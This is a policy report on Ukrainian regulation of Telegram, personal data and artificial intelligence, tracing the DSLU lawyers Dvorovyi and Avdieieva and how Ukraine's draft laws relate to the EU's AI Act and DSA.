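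Pressure to ban Telegram grew in early 2026. After an attack in Lviv, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said the perpetrators had been recruited through Telegram, and the interior minister, Ihor Klymenko, said about half of all such recruitment took place there. *Block impossible to permit*, an article on the news site Censor.NET, reports these statements and doubts about whether a ban would work. The cybersecurity expert Kostiantyn Korsun told the site that Ukraine could slow Telegram down or put pressure on its advertising income, but could not block it completely.

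In his 2026 paper, Dvorovyi mentions the officials' calls for restrictions but doesn't say whether Ukraine should block Telegram. He complains that Ukraine has almost no serious discussion of platform regulation, or that the discussion relies on a simplified idea of how platforms work.

Mykola Kniazhytskyi, a member of parliament and co-author of bill No. 11115, said in a discussion reported in Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Telegram in Ukraine* that European standards would be sufficient in peacetime but not during a full-scale Russian attack. He pointed to Ukraine's ban on the Russian networks VKontakte and Odnoklassniki, whose audiences fell sharply even though people could still reach them through a VPN. An incomplete block can therefore still have a large effect, but the loss to lawful speech is much larger when most of the country gets its news from the blocked service.

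Ihor Rozkladai, the chief media-law expert at CEDEM, supported the idea behind the bill but doubted that Telegram would ever cooperate. He thought Ukraine could realistically achieve a legal basis for banning Telegram in the public sector. Kniazhytskyi's bill includes a ban on its use by state bodies, and the parliamentary committee has recommended the bill for a first reading, according to UNN's *VRU Committee supported the Telegram bill*.

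Such a restriction would be closer to the narrow targeting that Banisar and Dvorovyi recommended, and it would not affect private users. Ukraine has already tried a version of it. In September 2024, the National Security and Defence Council announced a ban on Telegram on official devices, with an exception for people who needed it for their work. According to Korsun, a clarification reduced the ban to a recommendation within two hours.

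The DSA's risk assessment duty might not apply to Telegram, because it covers only services above a threshold number of EU users. Viktoriia Podhorna, a member of parliament's digital transformation committee, told Censor.NET that Telegram significantly underreports its European users. Ukraine could set a lower threshold in its own law to suit its population, but it would still need a way to make Telegram comply.

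## Data protection and artificial intelligence in the organisation's work

Banisar and Dvorovyi cited Telegram's handling of personal data as one reason to take the threat from the platform seriously. At DSLU, however, Dvorovyi's colleague Tetiana Avdieieva does most of the work on privacy reform and AI. The Center for Civil Liberties lists her and Anna Ludva, another lawyer, as DSLU's experts. Dvorovyi has made no known public statement on how to regulate AI, and his colleagues' views are not evidence of his own.

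### The personal data bill

Ukraine's data protection law dates from 2010 and follows an EU directive of 1995. The EU has since replaced that directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Ukraine has to bring its law into line with the GDPR before it can join the EU. Bill No. 8153, from October 2022, is meant to do this. It passed its first reading on 20 November 2024, according to the law firm Linklaters, and on 3 December 2025 parliament's human-rights committee discussed preparing it for the second reading.

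The text was still under revision six months later. Yulia Derkachenko, who handles information rights for Ukraine's ombudsman, said that Council of Europe experts had assessed it favourably and that a working group would now meet to finish it, according to ZMINA's *Ukraine to establish new personal data protection agency* (2026).

The bill would let people see, correct and delete the data that others hold about them, move it to another service, and seek protection from automated decisions. Organisations would have 72 hours to report a data breach to the supervisory authority.

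One article of the bill could cause trouble for the journalists DSLU advises. Anyone who films openly in the street or at a public event would first have to inform the people there, in a way that lets them object. A reporter who arrives just after a missile strike could hardly do this. As SUD.UA's *No one will be able to approach you with a camera* (2026) points out, the bill exempts journalism from many other duties but, read literally, not from this one.

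A separate bill, No. 6177, would create a national commission for both personal data and access to public information. The ombudsman supervises data protection, a role that Derkachenko called unnatural for the office. The office received 2,254 complaints about privacy in 2025. Under the government's accession roadmap, the commission should be working by the end of 2026, but the bill had not become law at the start of June 2026.

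At a conference in Kyiv in late May 2026, Avdieieva said that the EU's key demand for the commission was political independence, so neither parties nor bodies under political influence should appoint its members. She suggested copying the competitive selection procedure of the National Council of Television and Radio Broadcasting.

That model only partly meets her own test, because the president appoints half of the National Council's members, as Dvorovyi and his co-authors acknowledged in 2023. A competition can filter out unqualified candidates, but it can't make whoever chooses among the rest independent. Avdieieva also doubted that Ukraine could find enough people who understand European law, data processing and the technology behind it.

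The commission's independence would matter most when the state itself wants the data, because a supervisor that depended on the government would find it hard to refuse. The Center for Civil Liberties' *Protecting personal data, information, and communication privacy* warns that parliament is increasingly considering bills to give security and law-enforcement agencies direct, automated access to state and private databases.

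### Personal data in Dvorovyi's own work

No available source connects Dvorovyi with drafting either bill. His known contribution to the subject is a few passages in the February 2025 opinion he wrote with Banisar, which is mainly about platforms.

The bill Banisar and Dvorovyi reviewed prohibited platforms from processing children's data for commercial purposes. A commercial service processes data even when it stores a child's login. They warned that the ban might keep children off the internet altogether, violating their rights to information and expression. They advised parliament to remove the provision and discuss it as part of the new data protection law.

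They also objected to a complaints procedure that required account holders who refused to remove a post to disclose personal details, including a physical address. Someone could file a complaint simply to find out where a critic lived. The bill defined a media outlet so broadly that the term could cover a private person with a modest following. They wanted the law to protect these personal details unless disclosure was necessary and proportionate.

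The bill also allowed the Security Service to use "special methods" to detect threats. Banisar and Dvorovyi reminded parliament that the European Convention on Human Rights requires surveillance to be lawful, necessary and proportionate, with proper authorisation and oversight.

In all three cases they treat privacy and free expression as parts of the same problem. People speak less freely if a stranger can obtain their address or the state can watch them without oversight.

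### Facial recognition in wartime

DSLU's earliest traceable AI work came after the full-scale invasion, with support from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which helps civil-society groups take part in debates on AI. Before the invasion, ECNL's partner in Ukraine was CEDEM, Dvorovyi's former employer. In 2021 the two organisations held events and produced materials on deepfakes and facial recognition for campaigners without a technical background.

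After the invasion, ECNL supported work by CEDEM and DSLU on how AI affects civilians in wartime, particularly the use of facial recognition under martial law. After an online discussion, Ukrainian officials asked the partners to draft recommendations and assess how some public-sector AI applications affected human rights. ECNL does not name the applications or say which partner assessed them, so DSLU's share of the work is uncertain.

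If facial recognition software wrongly matched a civilian to a wanted person at a checkpoint, soldiers might detain him before anyone checked the match. An impact assessment is a review of the risk of such errors before an agency starts using the system. Officials had apparently accepted the need for one, although no Ukrainian AI law required it.

### Avdieieva and the state's AI documents

Avdieieva has since worked on AI policy at national and European level. The *AI Committee* page of the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine lists about 35 members, mostly from universities, companies and public bodies. They include Avdieieva and a lawyer from CEDEM, but not Dvorovyi.

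*Tetiana Avdieieva*, a short profile on the website of the Center for Civil Liberties, a partner organisation, credits her as co-author of "most state regulatory documents in the field of AI". This is a large claim for such a source, and the profile does not list the documents. The ministry credits another member of the committee, Hordii Rumiantsev, with developing the text of the most important one, the White Paper of June 2024. Avdieieva may have contributed to it, but it is unclear how much.

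According to the biography, she helped to finalise the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets principles for national legislation and for public bodies' use of AI. Ukraine announced that it had signed the treaty on 15 May 2025, according to Bilyk (2025), in *Ukraine Signs AI Convention*. Odessa Journal reported that the treaty takes effect in Ukraine only after parliament ratifies it, and that it is largely voluntary for private companies.

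She also worked on HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing the impact of AI systems on human rights. Ukraine's version is meant to let developers rate their own products as low, medium or high risk before any law requires it. Self-rating is cheap and fast, and it teaches companies the questions a regulator will later ask. But companies have an interest in giving themselves a low rating, and nobody has to check the ratings under a voluntary scheme.

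### The EU's AI Act

The law that Ukraine has to match is the AI Act, EU Regulation 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates particular uses of AI according to their risk, as Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* explains:

| Risk | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work or school; live facial recognition by police in public places, with limited exceptions | Banned |
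| High | Recruitment; loans; diagnosis of disease; biometric identification in criminal investigations | Testing, transparency and human supervision |
| Limited | Chatbots; systems that generate content | Users must know that they are dealing with AI or its output |
| Minimal | Video games; spam filters | No duties under the act |

General-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have rules of their own, and these are stricter for models that pose systemic risks.

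The duties take effect in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until December 2027, the business newspaper Ekonomichna Pravda reported. On 29 June 2026, the Council gave final approval to the amending regulation, which also bans AI practices that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

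The delay gives Ukraine's drafters more time, but it also means they are working from high-risk rules that no European regulator has yet enforced.

### From voluntary rules to a Ukrainian law

The October 2023 roadmap from the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine proposed to move "from smaller to larger", starting with tools outside legislation and passing a law only once companies had had time to prepare. Oleksandr Bornyakov, then deputy minister, argued that drastic moves could slow the industry down, according to the ministry.

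The *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine* (Rumiantsev, 2024) developed this into a two-stage plan, with the first stage lasting two to three years. It presents the plan as a consultation text, not official public policy.

*Regulation of artificial intelligence* (Kozhukhar and Petrenko, 2026) describes the first-stage tools, which include voluntary labels that disclose a system's design and training data, guidance for particular sectors, a code of conduct, and a "sandbox" in which companies test products under state supervision. In its first year the sandbox received 90 applications, and 15 products passed an audit, according to dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law*. Mezha's *Ethical implementation of AI* reports that fourteen companies, including Grammarly and MacPaw, set up a self-regulatory body with CEDEM as its secretariat.

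The White Paper leaves out defence, on the ground that restrictions would put Ukraine at a disadvantage against Russia. It would be hard to ask a country under attack to accept limits that its enemy ignores. But the exemption also affects facial recognition under martial law, the problem on which DSLU began its AI work. Both the army and the police can use this technology, and the future law will protect civilians much less if officials can describe most wartime uses as defence.

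Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital minister, defended the slow approach on 18 June 2025. "We definitely won't adopt European acts word for word," he said, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine will not mirror EU AI rules* (2025). He argued that Ukraine had no AI market on the EU's scale that needed strict regulation and still had time to adopt the European acts.

His argument is stronger for organisations that develop AI than for those that use it. The AI Act covers both, and the Ukrainian state is an enthusiastic user. About three million people used the AI agent in the government's Diia app within a month of its launch in May 2026, according to SUD.UA's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026). If such a system misleads a citizen about a fine, that person needs a remedy whether or not Ukraine has a large AI industry.

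In October 2025 the government still planned to wait before legislating on AI. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *AI regulation* (2025) gives 2027 as the target for a culture of self-regulation and 2030 for bringing legislation into line with EU standards. EU accession changed this schedule when, in March 2026, the European Commission made alignment on AI one of its conditions for membership. In April, Ukraine's national programme for adapting to EU law provided for a separate law on AI.

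A working group on the bill held its first meeting in June 2026 at a parliamentary committee, according to SUD.UA's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026). The group was then discussing the concept and structure of the bill, which the ministry hoped to develop during 2026. It has more than 100 participants, including members of parliament, officials, civil-society organisations and foreign experts. The published reports name none of them, so it is unclear whether DSLU or Dvorovyi takes part.

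The legal website Constitutionalist had already published a full draft bill in May 2026. It covers AI systems and general-purpose models and provides for state supervision. There is no evidence that the working group adopted it as a starting point.

### Where platform law meets AI

Dvorovyi's own field overlaps with AI because large platforms use software to decide what to show people and what to remove. In his 2026 paper, he lists transparent recommendation systems among the DSA's protections for users, but he does not mention the AI Act.

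The DSA covers a platform's duties to its users, while the AI Act covers what the makers and users of an AI system must do about its risks. In June 2023, automated filters removed videos of Russian attacks near Kyiv. If this happened to a journalist in the EU, the DSA would help by giving them the right to be told the reasons and to complain. The AI Act's risk tiers would help less, since the nearest example in the Council's list is a spam filter, for which the Act imposes no duties.

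Both the AI Act and the DSA apply to a fabricated battlefield video. The AI Act requires transparency about generated content, and the DSA requires the largest platforms to examine the risks of spreading it. If Ukraine writes its versions of the two laws separately, it could end up with conflicting definitions or two regulators for one video. Under the April 2026 checklist to which Dvorovyi contributed, candidate countries should therefore check their DSA laws against the AI Act.

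The White Paper also proposes that reputable non-governmental organisations examine complaints about AI-related violations on platforms and pass them to the companies. This role resembles that of the DSA's "trusted flaggers", and DSLU would be an obvious candidate for it. However, the proposal does not require companies to respond, so an organisation in that role could get no reply, as happened when Ukraine's media regulator wrote to Telegram.

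Staffing may be the harder problem. Ukraine plans new supervision of personal data, AI and platforms within a few years, and all three need lawyers who understand both EU law and software. Avdieieva and Dvorovyi have warned of staff shortages.
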